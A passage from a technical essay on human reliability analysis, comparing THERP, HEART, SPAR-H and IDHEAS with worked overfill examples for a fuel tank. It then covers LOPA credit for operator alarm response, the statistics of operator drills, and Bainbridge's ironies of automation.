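|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

The curve is based more on expert judgement than on measurement. The analyst also has to decide whether the alarm needs diagnosis. If the operator at HSE's tank only has to recognise a familiar alarm and make a practised response, the alarm table gives an error probability of 0.0001. If the operator has to work out what is happening, the probability is above 0.1, because five minutes falls between the first two rows of the curve. The decision therefore changes the estimate at least a thousandfold, before the analyst has considered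 the display or the operator's training.

### HEART: one task and its aggravating conditions

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985 as a quicker method for engineers. The analyst treats the task as a whole, picks the closest of nine generic tasks, each with its own error probability, and then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. The generic error probability is 0.0004 for a completely familiar, well-designed and highly practised task, 0.02 for a routine and rapid task needing little skill, and 0.16 for a complex task needing a high level of understanding.

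HEART lists 38 error-producing conditions, each with the most it could multiply the error probability. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply it by 17, a shortage of time by 11, and poor feedback from the system by 4. The analyst judges what proportion of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

HEP = generic value × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each condition

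The alarm response could count as a routine, rapid task, which has a value of 0.02. If 40% of the full effect of time shortage applies, its bracketed term is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 5. If half the full effect of poor feedback applies, its bracketed term is 2.5. The HEP is then 0.02 × 5 × 2.5, or 0.25.

The calculation takes a minute, but a second analyst could easily get a different answer. If the second analyst classed the task as completely familiar, they would start at 0.0004 and arrive at 0.005, fifty times lower than the first analyst's result. Both could defend their classification, since even an experienced operator may never have seen this particular alarm.

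HEART appeals to designers mainly because each condition suggests a remedy. In the example, removing the time shortage would divide the HEP by 5 and improving the feedback would divide it by 2.5, so the company would first try to give its operators more time.

### SPAR-H: a worked example

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, uses only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking, even a simple decision to act. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends that analysts include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out, because operators rarely act without thinking first.

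The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. A factor with no significant influence counts as nominal and has a multiplier of 1. The others raise or lower the base value. Finally, the analyst adds the two results.

For HSE's tank, assume an operator needs one minute to close the valve, including a small margin. An average operator takes three minutes to diagnose the problem, and a quick one takes two. With five minutes before the trip, the operator has four for diagnosis, so the available time is nominal. If everything else is nominal too, the HEP is 0.01 + 0.001, or 0.011.

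Good conditions can lower this estimate. SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis value by 0.1 when the diagnosis is obvious, which requires a single event, clear indications and operators who have met the situation before, at least in training. It multiplies the value by another 0.5 if the display makes the job easier. The probability of a diagnosis error is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, and the total is 0.0015, or about one failure in 670 alarms.

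Now suppose that a telephone call takes up the first two minutes. After setting aside a minute for the valve, the operator has two minutes for diagnosis, which is barely adequate and carries a multiplier of 10. The tank's display is also behind other windows, as it was at Buncefield. A poor display has another multiplier of 10. Diagnosis now comes to 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which would make failure certain. SPAR-H has a correction for large products:

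HEP = (base value × product of multipliers) ÷ [base value × (product of multipliers − 1) + 1]

With a base value of 0.01 and a product of 100, this gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or 0.50. Adding the action hardly changes it.

| Conditions | Diagnosis | Action | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious alarm, good display | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0015 |
| All factors nominal | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Little time | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
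| Little time, poor display, corrected | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Little time, poor display, high stress, corrected | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

If the tank's level control failed once every ten years, the nominal operator would let the petrol reach the trip about once every 900 years, and an operator with little time and a poor display would let it do so once every 20 years. The 0.10 for little time alone happens to equal the lowest probability of failure that HSE allows for an ordinary alarm and its operator together.

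The rules for using the correction can give a worse situation a lower probability of error. Whaley and colleagues call for the correction when a result exceeds 1, while the original SPAR-H report of 2005 called for it when three or more factors were negative. Little time and a poor display together give exactly 1, so neither rule applies and the estimated probability stays at 1. Adding high stress makes both rules apply, and the correction lowers the probability to 0.67. Applying the correction in both cases, as in the table, avoids this inconsistency.

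Analysts also have to avoid counting one problem twice. If the operator lost those two minutes because of the hidden window rather than the telephone, Whaley and colleagues would have the analyst choose either time or display as the main influence, which gives an error probability of 0.10 instead of 0.50. Extra time lowers the estimated probability of a diagnosis error only when more than about 30 minutes remain after subtracting the time needed to act, and no operator at this tank would have that long.

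### When a second person checks

Suppose a supervisor stands behind the operator and checks the diagnosis. If each of them gets it wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. But they look at the same screen, hear the same remarks and probably trust each other, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails if the first one has. In the table, N is the second person's HEP when working independently, here 0.01.

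| Dependence | Second person's HEP after the first has failed | With N = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.51 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

With high dependence, the supervisor misses half of the operator's errors, so the check gives a twofold improvement instead of the expected hundredfold one. Choosing a better supervisor would not help much, because even if N were zero, the equations would still give a failure probability of 0.5 at high dependence and 0.05 at low dependence. The company would gain more by giving the supervisor a different instrument or a separate calculation.

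Analysts disagree about when to assume dependence. In THERP, they assume it by default between small steps, such as pressing one button after another, and must justify treating the steps as independent. SPAR-H applies the equations to whole tasks, where Whaley and colleagues consider dependence the exception. They attribute it to a mindset. If the crew has misunderstood the situation, every task that rests on the misunderstanding is likely to go wrong until new information corrects it. Misleading feedback, disbelief in an instrument and resemblance to a familiar event can all sustain the mistaken belief.

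At Texas City, the crew's belief that gas was trapped led them to make several errors. An analyst who treated these errors as independent, each with a probability of 0.01, would have concluded that such a sequence was practically impossible.

### What IDHEAS changes

*The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) traces the NRC's newer method to a November 2006 memorandum. The practical version, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, came out in October 2022. It divides the mental work more finely than SPAR-H, into detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action and coordination between teams. Each can fail in its own way and has its own base probability.

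IDHEAS-ECA separates the probability that the crew runs out of time from the probability that it gets the task wrong with enough time, instead of treating time as one of eight multipliers. To calculate the probability of running out of time, the analyst estimates how the time needed varies from crew to crew and compares this range with the time available.

Suppose that operators at the tank take four minutes on average to diagnose the problem and close the valve, and that their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute. With five minutes available, 16% will be too late, even though the average operator finishes with a minute to spare. The SPAR-H calculation treated this amount of time as nominal and gave a total HEP of 0.011. If the telephone call leaves only three minutes, 84% will be too late.

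IDHEAS-ECA also combines most performance shaping factors by adding their effects. Two factors that each multiply the error probability by 10 would together multiply it by 1 + 9 + 9, or 19, whereas SPAR-H would multiply it by 100. With a base probability of 0.01, IDHEAS-ECA would give 0.19, which needs no correction to keep it below 1.

The NRC has replaced the choice between five levels of dependence with a model of how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task. A missed alarm may leave less time for the next action, or a wrong diagnosis may make a correct reading look like an instrument fault. The analyst recalculates the HEP for the second task under those conditions. This takes more work than using THERP's equations, but it identifies specific problems the company can fix.

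### Predictions against real crews

For decades, analysts mostly compared human reliability analysis (HRA) methods with each other. The International HRA Empirical Study compared the methods' predictions with what crews did, a difference that *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* stresses. Fourteen licensed nuclear crews worked through accident scenarios in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen HRA teams made predictions from descriptions of the scenarios, without seeing the results. Most methods were used by only one team. According to the NRC, Halden's researchers interpreted the crews' performance, and an independent group of experts compared it with the predictions.

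The analysts had to predict nine actions after the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets radioactive water from the reactor into the steam circuit, and four after a loss of feedwater. In the straightforward tube rupture, one of the 14 crews took too long to isolate the damaged steam generator. In a harder version, a break in a steam line hid the usual signs of radiation, and seven crews took too long, although the equipment and training were the same.

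The HRA teams' estimates for a single action commonly differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by about a hundred. Most methods had only one team, so nobody could tell how much of this variation came from the method and how much from the people using it. The US HRA Empirical Study was designed to find out. It used four crews in a training simulator at an American plant and nine HRA teams, with at least two teams applying each of four methods. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview staff, which the earlier study had not allowed (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*).

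Estimates from teams using the same method still differed, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. The teams' work diaries showed that they spent very different amounts of time on the analysis and examined the scenarios in different ways. A set of multipliers cannot remove such differences if one analyst has noticed that the crew will be looking at the wrong indicator and another has not.

Neither study could verify a small HEP. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure probability could still be as high as 0.19, with 95% confidence. With four crews, the limit is 0.53. Confirming that the probability is no higher than 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The studies are much better evidence about which actions are difficult, and why, than about whether an operator fails once in 100 times or once in 1,000.

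### How far to trust the numbers

The methods rest on little data, and they share much of it. A later review of HEART covered some 35,000 papers and found 175 usable sources, which supported most of HEART's generic values, although some needed revision. SPAR-H's own documents did not clearly explain where its multipliers came from, but Boring and Blackman (2007) traced most of them to THERP in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Because SPAR-H borrowed from THERP, agreement between their estimates for an operator is weak confirmation.

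Where data are missing, experts estimate the probabilities. In the early 1980s the NRC was studying how to obtain error probabilities from expert judgement. For IDHEAS-ECA, it interviewed developers of HRA methods about how various factors affect errors. Experts may know a great deal about what makes a task hard but still be unable to tell an error probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001, because nobody sees enough failures to learn the difference.

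The treatment of wrong decisions is a more serious weakness. In 1992, Dougherty's *Context and human reliability analysis* already described errors of diagnosis and decision as a recognised omission. An analyst can estimate the chance that an operator omits a required action because the procedure lists that action, but there is no such list of harmful actions that seem reasonable at the time. At Toledo, an analysis of the alarms on the gas plant's tower would have included the failure to respond to them, but it would probably have missed the decision to send naphtha into a plant that was out of service, which started the overflow. An analyst could use SPAR-H to assign a probability to this decision, but only after someone had identified it as a possibility.

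Very low estimates are especially suspect. Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single HEP should fall below 0.00001. They point out that heart attacks kill men in their forties at a rate of about one per million hours, so an analysis that estimates a one-in-a-million chance of error also has to consider the chance that the operator dies. They also reject the argument that operators with plenty of time will eventually get it right. The crew at Three Mile Island had hours and still did not correct their mistakes in time to prevent the accident.

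Even a rough HRA estimate is better than leaving human error out of a risk assessment, which in effect assigns it a probability, usually zero. Analysts can now also use simulator data to correct their methods. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) describes using such data to test methods, show practitioners which details of a scenario matter, and study basic questions such as the effect of digital displays. The NRC also collects results from crews' regular simulator training, which over time should yield far more runs than a special study can.

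This defence works best when a company compares designs. In the SPAR-H example, the poor display makes failure about five times as likely when time is short, and the company should fix the display whether the true HEP is 0.5 or 0.2. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the final edition of THERP, lists finding such error-prone equipment and procedures as its second purpose. The defence is much weaker when a company uses an HEP of 0.01 instead of 0.1 to show that it doesn't need another safeguard, because two competent analysts could differ by that much.

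### Digital control rooms and AI advice

THERP's tables describe control rooms with switches, dials and rows of alarm lights. On a computer screen, the operator has to find the right page before reading anything and can easily click on the wrong tank. New experiments are beginning to supply data on screen-based work. Idaho National Laboratory has proposed a framework called SHEEP that supplements full-scale studies with experiments that use simplified computer simulators and non-expert participants. Its database covers 36 students and 36 professional operators. Researchers are using it to examine whether THERP's dependence equations fit what people do and whether the method needs all five levels of dependence.

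The results will need careful interpretation, because a student at a simplified simulator may make different mistakes from a licensed operator. Comparing the two groups on the same tasks can at least show how large the difference is.

One of the generic tasks in HEART, a method from the 1980s, is responding correctly to a system command when an automated supervisory system interprets the plant's state accurately. Its error probability is 0.00002, the lowest in the method. Using this value for an operator with an AI assistant would assume that the AI's interpretation is accurate, which the analyst still has to establish.

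SPAR-H gives a rough idea of how accurate the assistant would need to be. Suppose that correct advice acts like a good display, which halves the diagnosis error from 0.01 to 0.005, and that wrong advice acts like a misleading display, which multiplies it by 50, to 0.5. The advice then increases the operator's overall error rate if it is wrong more than about once in 100 alarms. An assistant that is right 95% of the time could therefore make an operator less reliable if the operator was already right 99% of the time. These multipliers come from ordinary instruments, though, and an operator who can easily check the advice may do much better.

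An operator's check of the AI has the same weakness as the supervisor's check. If the AI is wrong once in 100 times and the operator independently misses one in 100 of its errors, an error gets through once in 10,000 times. With high dependence, an error gets through about once in 200 times. Automation bias would move the rate towards once in 200, as would a stuck gauge that misleads both the AI and the operator. THERP's equations were written for people and do not show which level of dependence fits an operator and an AI. Finding that level requires experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong.

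## When can a risk assessment count on an operator's response?

A company that relies on its operators to stop an accident has to estimate how much protection they provide, because the estimate determines whether it needs another safeguard. A widely used method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which British fuel depots adopted after Buncefield to assess the risk of overfilling their tanks.

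The analyst starts with an initiating event and its frequency per year. Each protection layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The analyst multiplies the event's frequency by the PFD of every layer to find how often the accident would happen despite them. If that frequency exceeds the company's target, the plant needs another layer or a better one. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event.

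### The same tank, calculated twice

Suppose, for illustration, that the gauge on HSE's example tank sticks during a delivery once in ten years (0.1 per year), that the alarm and the operator together fail one time in ten, and that the automatic trip fails one time in a hundred.

The trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) could be estimated from its test records. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives the usual approximation, which is the yearly rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the interval between tests in years. Half the interval is used because that is how long, on average, a hidden failure has been there when a test reveals it. A trip that fails this way once in 50 years and is tested every year has a PFD of 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01.

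Overflow frequency = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

If the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge, as the alarms at Buncefield did, no alarm sounds when the gauge sticks, and the operator has nothing to respond to. For this initiating event, the alarm and operator have a PFD of 1.

Overflow frequency = 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years

The operator is as competent as before, but the tank overflows ten times as often. If the trip also used that gauge, the tank would overflow every time the gauge stuck, which happens once in ten years.

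The alarm can still protect the tank against other initiating events, so the analyst has to calculate each one separately. In the table, each event happens once in ten years.

| Initiating event | PFD of alarm and operator | PFD of trip | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The operator sends petrol to the wrong tank | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| An inlet valve leaks and lets in petrol meant for another tank | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
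| Total | | | 0.0021 |

The operator who chose the wrong tank gets no credit for correcting the mistake. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains that the cause of the error, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, may still be present when the alarm sounds. Under these rules, the calculated frequency is about one overflow every 480 years. Crediting the operator in all three rows would give one every 3,300 years.

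### What an operator needs to earn credit

Chambers, an engineer at HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL), describes three arrangements in which HSE gives no credit for an operator's response because the operator is not independent. The operator may rely on the sensor and alarm display of the basic process control system, act through a valve that belongs to a different protection layer, or have other demands on their time. The last condition would exclude most people who run a control room alone. Bridges and colleagues, who are process safety consultants, are more lenient. They allow credit for a response to an alarm on the basic process control system, provided the analyst has not already counted that system as a protection layer.

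A risk assessment can count on an operator's response only if the signal is clear and the protection layer is complete. HSL describes a complete layer as "detect – think – do", but Chambers found that companies often claimed credit for detection alone.

Operators also need written instructions for responding to alarms. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide for each alarm, with steps for responding immediately, deciding whether the alarm is real, finding and fixing the cause, and working around the problem if that fails. Many companies have put these guides into the control system, where operators can open them with one click.

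Everyone who might face the alarm has to practise the response, including people who cover for illness and holidays. Bridges and colleagues estimate the benefit with a formula adapted from SPAR-H and their firm's own data. It starts from an error probability of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on *n*, the number of times a year an operator meets the alarm, in a drill or for real:

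Practice factor = (250 ÷ *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* ÷ 1,000)²

The second term is negligible for a rare alarm. If every other condition is ideal, an operator who meets the alarm four times a year has an error probability of about 0.01. The probability rises to 0.022 for an alarm met once a year and 0.087 for one met once in ten years, which is barely low enough for a risk assessment to count on the response.

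Conditions are rarely ideal. The method doubles the error probability for slight fatigue and multiplies it by 20 if written procedures are no more than 75% accurate or are missing where people need them. Bridges and colleagues describe both conditions as normal for the process industry. Under those conditions, an operator who practised once a year would have an error probability of 0.88 and earn no credit. The multipliers are rough, and consultants who help companies improve their procedures have a reason to rate existing ones poorly. But if the method is approximately right, most plants would have to improve before they could count on their operators.

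Finally, the company has to audit the arrangement. Bridges and colleagues suggest a first audit after a year and then one every five years, to check that the training and drills still happen and that their results support the PFD. Chambers sees an unsolved problem here, because a test can show that a trip still works as well as it did when new, but it is difficult to establish the same about a person.

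### The time budget

Bridges and colleagues define a maximum allowable response time. It runs from the moment the measured value reaches the alarm setting to the last moment at which action can still prevent the accident. The operator earns credit only if

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ maximum allowable response time

They usually want this limit to be no more than half the process safety time. It should also exceed 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and 10 minutes if somebody has to go out into the plant. The process safety time therefore has to be more than 10 minutes for a control-room response and more than 20 minutes for one in the plant.

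Detection can take much longer than the few seconds needed to hear an alarm. Bridges and colleagues set the detection time at four hours or more for a problem that operators would notice only on rounds they make every four hours. When detection depends on a laboratory sample, the detection time includes the wait for the next sample, the analysis and the report.

Decision time is harder to estimate. Assessors' guesses varied so much that the method sets it at five minutes for a simple process that needs little or no diagnosis, and ten minutes for a complex one where the operator has to work out the cause. Both values assume a clear signal, a staffed control room and a troubleshooting guide.

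Suppose the operator of HSE's tank takes half a minute to notice the alarm. Closing a valve from the control room takes one minute, and sending someone to a manual valve takes six.

| Part of the response | Valve closed from the control room | Manual valve |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Decision | 5 min | 5 min |
| Action | 1 min | 6 min |
| Total | 6.5 min | 11.5 min |

The alarm sounds five minutes before the petrol reaches the trip. Neither response is fast enough on this time budget, so the company could not count on the operator to stop the flow. The operator might still do so in time, since many people would recognise a high-level alarm in much less than five minutes.

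The company could give the operator more time by storing slightly less petrol. If it lowered both the alarm and the normal fill level by eight centimetres, the operator would have seven minutes before the trip. The process safety time would rise from 12 minutes to 14, so the response would also meet the half-time rule. The tank would hold 40 cubic metres less, or 0.4% of its capacity. To rely on the manual valve instead, the company would have to store about 220 cubic metres less.

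Bridges and colleagues accept expert judgement alone as the basis for giving an operator's response a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, has explicit instructions, can respond without involving several people, and gets feedback that the action has worked. Otherwise the company has to support the value with a calculation or drills.

### Why the usual value is 0.1

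Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar give 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator's response to an alarm will fail on demand in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017). That figure assumes that the action is simple and well documented, and that there are clear, reliable signs it is necessary. They warn that a poorly performing layer of protection could easily fail half the time.

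The probability that an operator fails to respond is partly an estimate. A table published by HSE gives 0.1 per demand as typical for operator action and 0.01 as the best. Bridges and colleagues put the best case at 0.1 or slightly lower, even at a company with excellent control of working conditions. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula, which gives 0.01 for an operator who practises four times a year in ideal conditions.

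This value is also the limit on what a company can claim under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Under the standard, a company cannot claim that its ordinary control system, including alarms, reduces risk more than tenfold. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any alarm for which a company claims more as part of a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL is a grade of reliability that also determines how rigorously engineers must design and maintain the system. SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) between 0.1 and 0.01, and SIL 2 covers those between 0.01 and 0.001. A company that wants to claim 0.01 for an operator has to show that the sensor, the person and the valve together achieve it.

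A single value hides large differences between operators' conditions. Compared with the SPAR-H results for this tank, 0.1 is nine times too pessimistic for an operator under nominal conditions and five times too optimistic for one with little time and a poor display.

Analysts can also easily confuse a PFD of 0.1 for the operator alone with a PFD of 0.1 for the whole alarm layer. If the alarm equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten, the layer's PFD is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19, because both must work. For the whole layer to reach 0.1, each would have to fail only about one time in 20. An analyst who counted the alarm and the operator as two separate layers would multiply their PFDs and get 0.01, which is 19 times too low.

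Companies differ widely in how much risk reduction they credit to alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, which found that some companies allow no credit and others allow a hundredfold reduction. Stauffer, whose consultancy, exida, carried out the survey, writes in *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)* that about 10% of respondents took no credit, 35% took some credit but less than tenfold, and 43% took exactly tenfold. In the tank example with an independent alarm, no credit would give one overflow in 1,000 years and hundredfold credit would give one in 100,000 years, for the same tank and operator.

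Some companies check the value case by case. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a method developed at Dow Chemical that an assessment team can complete in about 15 minutes. The team estimates the time needed and the effect of working conditions to determine whether a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 is justified. The method can indicate that an operator might deserve more credit, but it cannot justify a PFD of 0.01.

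### No credit for a new problem

Bridges and colleagues give no decision time for a fault that nobody has seen before. They call such a fault "Beyond LOPA" (layer of protection analysis), and a company cannot claim credit for an operator's ability to diagnose it.

The exclusion follows from the other conditions. Nobody can write or rehearse a response to an unforeseen fault, or say how long diagnosing it will take. Extra time may not help either, because the crew may misdiagnose the fault, as the crew at Texas City did.

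Operators sometimes solve new problems, as the Toledo crew did in 2019, and an assessment that leaves out such successes overstates the danger of the plant. That is usually safer than understating it, which would let a company remove a safeguard and rely on operators to improvise.

Under LOPA, operators earn credit for responses so well defined that an automatic trip could often perform them, but not for improvising, which is a main reason to keep people in the control room. Even in routine cases, operators have one advantage over a trip because, as Bridges and colleagues point out, they can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But an operator who had to notice, without any alarm, that an AI had chosen an unsafe set value would earn no credit, because they would have neither a clear signal nor a rehearsed response.

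### What the fuel depots claimed

After Buncefield, depots sent their assessments to HSE, and HSL examined a sample. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) compiled data from 15 assessments and reviewed seven in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (RR716). They accepted the companies' descriptions as given and did not inspect the sites.

The most common problem, found in all 15 assessments, was that analysts had copied values from the tables in IEC 61511 without enough justification. They usually set the probability of error in responding to an alarm at 0.1, with no evidence that this suited the site. The standard offers these values only as suggested ranges, and human error depends heavily on local conditions. Nine assessments gave their first protection layer a probability of failure on demand of 0.19. Chambers and colleagues discussed this value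 at length in only one case, where they thought it might be reasonable as a minimum.

Some analysts calculated extremely low frequencies for initiating events by dividing each event into steps and treating the steps as independent. Company A received 14 ethanol deliveries a year by ship. Its analyst assumed that a ship carried too much fuel once in 1,000 deliveries, that an outside inspector missed the excess one time in 1,000, and that the tank operator missed it one time in ten.

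Frequency = 14 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 per year, or once in about 700,000 years

The analyst then credited operators again, this time counting their monitoring of the level as a protection layer. Chambers and colleagues suspected that this counted the same monitoring twice and concluded that the company's initiating frequencies were too low.

Company B's analyst used HEART and accounted for the site's conditions. With 192 deliveries a year and an error probability of 0.048, the analyst estimated that staff would miscalculate the free space in the tank about nine times a year. Company B's initiating events totaled 11.8 per year, about 50,000 times the figure of 0.000235 for Company A's ethanol tanks. Company B had 14 times as many deliveries, which explains only a small part of the gap. Chambers and colleagues thought Company B's estimates might be too pessimistic.

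Many of the assessments also failed to show that their layers were independent. Company B had a float switch separate from its gauge, but the alarms from both appeared to go through the same programmable controller. Chambers and colleagues concluded that when a gauging system failure started the event, neither layer should get credit unless the calculation allowed for the shared parts. Company G listed gauge failure as an initiating event and then claimed credit for the gauge's own alarms. It also multiplied the accident frequency by 0.2 for trained staff and by 0.5 for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together reduced the estimate tenfold. The reviewers considered neither factor acceptable.

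In 11 of the 15 assessments, both protection layers were alarms that needed an operator to respond, and it was common for the operators who ran the transfer to answer the alarms as well. An operator who was distracted or had misunderstood which tank was filling could therefore make both layers fail.

Some of the assessments reached sound decisions despite their poor numbers. Eleven of the 15 recommended adding a SIL-rated system or replacing the existing high-level alarm with one, typically with a valve that closes automatically. Chambers and colleagues considered that a good position given the weaknesses they had found. But three assessments concluded that the existing safeguards met the target, and only one of the 15 tested how its conclusion would change if an assumption was wrong. In 2016, Chambers thought the industry's use of human reliability data was still problematic but slowly improving.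 He also warned that concentrating on the number can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the error.

### What 98 successful drills prove

A site can replace a copied value with its own data by testing its operators. Bridges and colleagues describe such drills at three companies, with sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. Bridges first reported the drills in 2010 and 2011. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. The operator passed by taking the right action within the maximum allowable response time. The tests covered every shift, most came with little warning, and each took no more than about 15 minutes.

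The companies ran 98 tests of 12 responses, and the operators passed every one. On average, they needed less than half the time allowed for each response. Bridges and colleagues treat all 12 as validated at a PFD of 0.1.

That conclusion is stronger than most of the individual results can support. If an operator's true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which that chance falls to 5%:

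*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten tests without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 0.26 on the probability of failure. Operators who failed one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. It takes 29 tests without a failure to bring the limit below 0.1. None of the 12 responses was tested more than 12 times, and four were tested only five times, for which the limit is 0.45.

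| Company | Responses | Tests | Average response time | Time allowed | Limit if all tests are pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 18 | 2.2–2.3 min | 10 min | 0.15 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 4.9–6.3 min | 15 or 30 min | 0.14 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 4.9–7.0 min | 15 min | 0.05 |
| All | 12 | 98 | | | 0.03 |

Pooling the tests gives a much better result, but it assumes that every response and every operator is equally reliable. The three sites considered this reasonable for similar tasks and similarly qualified people, because the results were the same for every alarm and operator. But they were the same because nobody failed, and five or ten tests without a failure could not have revealed a moderate difference between an easy response and a hard one. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a site might need to test only 5% to 10% of the combinations of person and task. That would save a lot of work but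 make the assumption even more important.

Requiring 95% confidence from the drills is arguably too demanding, since LOPA uses average values rather than upper limits. An analyst who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect a rate of 1 in 12, or 0.083, after ten tests without a failure. Under that assumption, ten such tests are enough to make 0.1 a reasonable estimate, but not enough to rule out a much higher rate.

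The drills were also easier than a real alarm. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate to allow for stress, but this has no effect when the observed rate is zero. If the upper limit on the error rate is doubled instead, a site would need 59 tests without an error to support a rate of 0.1. A unit with ten operators who each did the drill once a year would take about six years to complete that many tests for a single response. The pooled result for all 98 tests would still pass, with a doubled limit of 0.06.

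More importantly, the drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm. The card named the alarm that had supposedly sounded, so operators did not have to find it among others or decide whether to interrupt another task. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar cite a study of 11 vessel overflows in which most of the failures were in detection and diagnosis. Much less often, operators knew what to do but did it wrongly, for example by turning the wrong valve.

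With the pooled limit of 0.06, operators could miss only about 4% of alarms before the PFD rose above 0.1, even if the sensor and valve never failed. THERP's value for ten alarms sounding close together is 5%, which already exceeds that.

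## How well do people supervise automation?

The operators in the alarm drills were given a card naming the problem, but someone who supervises an automatic system has to notice for themselves that it has failed or is doing the wrong thing, while most of the display looks normal, and then take over. For decades, psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with students and only occasionally with trained plant operators.

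### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about process plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and a person has to step in. Her argument has five steps.

1. Designers automate the work they can specify in advance, which is mostly routine.
2. They leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including abnormal situations.
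3. An abnormal situation demands more skill than normal running, because something is already wrong with the process and the usual actions may not work.
4. Operators gain and keep that skill by controlling the process and seeing the results.
5. Automation takes away most of this practice.

The operator is left with a task that only someone who had been running the process by hand could do well.

She supported the fourth step with studies of process operators. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles quickly. When beginners do it, the output swings around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may now control the process like a beginner. If the process starts to swing after they take over, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have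 misjudged the correction.

Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing now, and building it takes time. In manually controlled plants, some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has five minutes to take over from an automatic system starts without that picture.

Bainbridge also argued that monitoring an automatic controller is an impossible task for a person. A company installs the controller because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person asked to check its decisions can't repeat the calculation in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. "Impossible" is too strong for many plants. An operator at HSE's tank can see that the level is too high without repeating any calculation, provided the reading comes from a second gauge. Her description fits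 better where an AI adjusts set values to save energy, because a poor choice may leave no obvious sign.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve slowly clogs, the controller opens it further and the flow stays normal. The operator may not notice a problem until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

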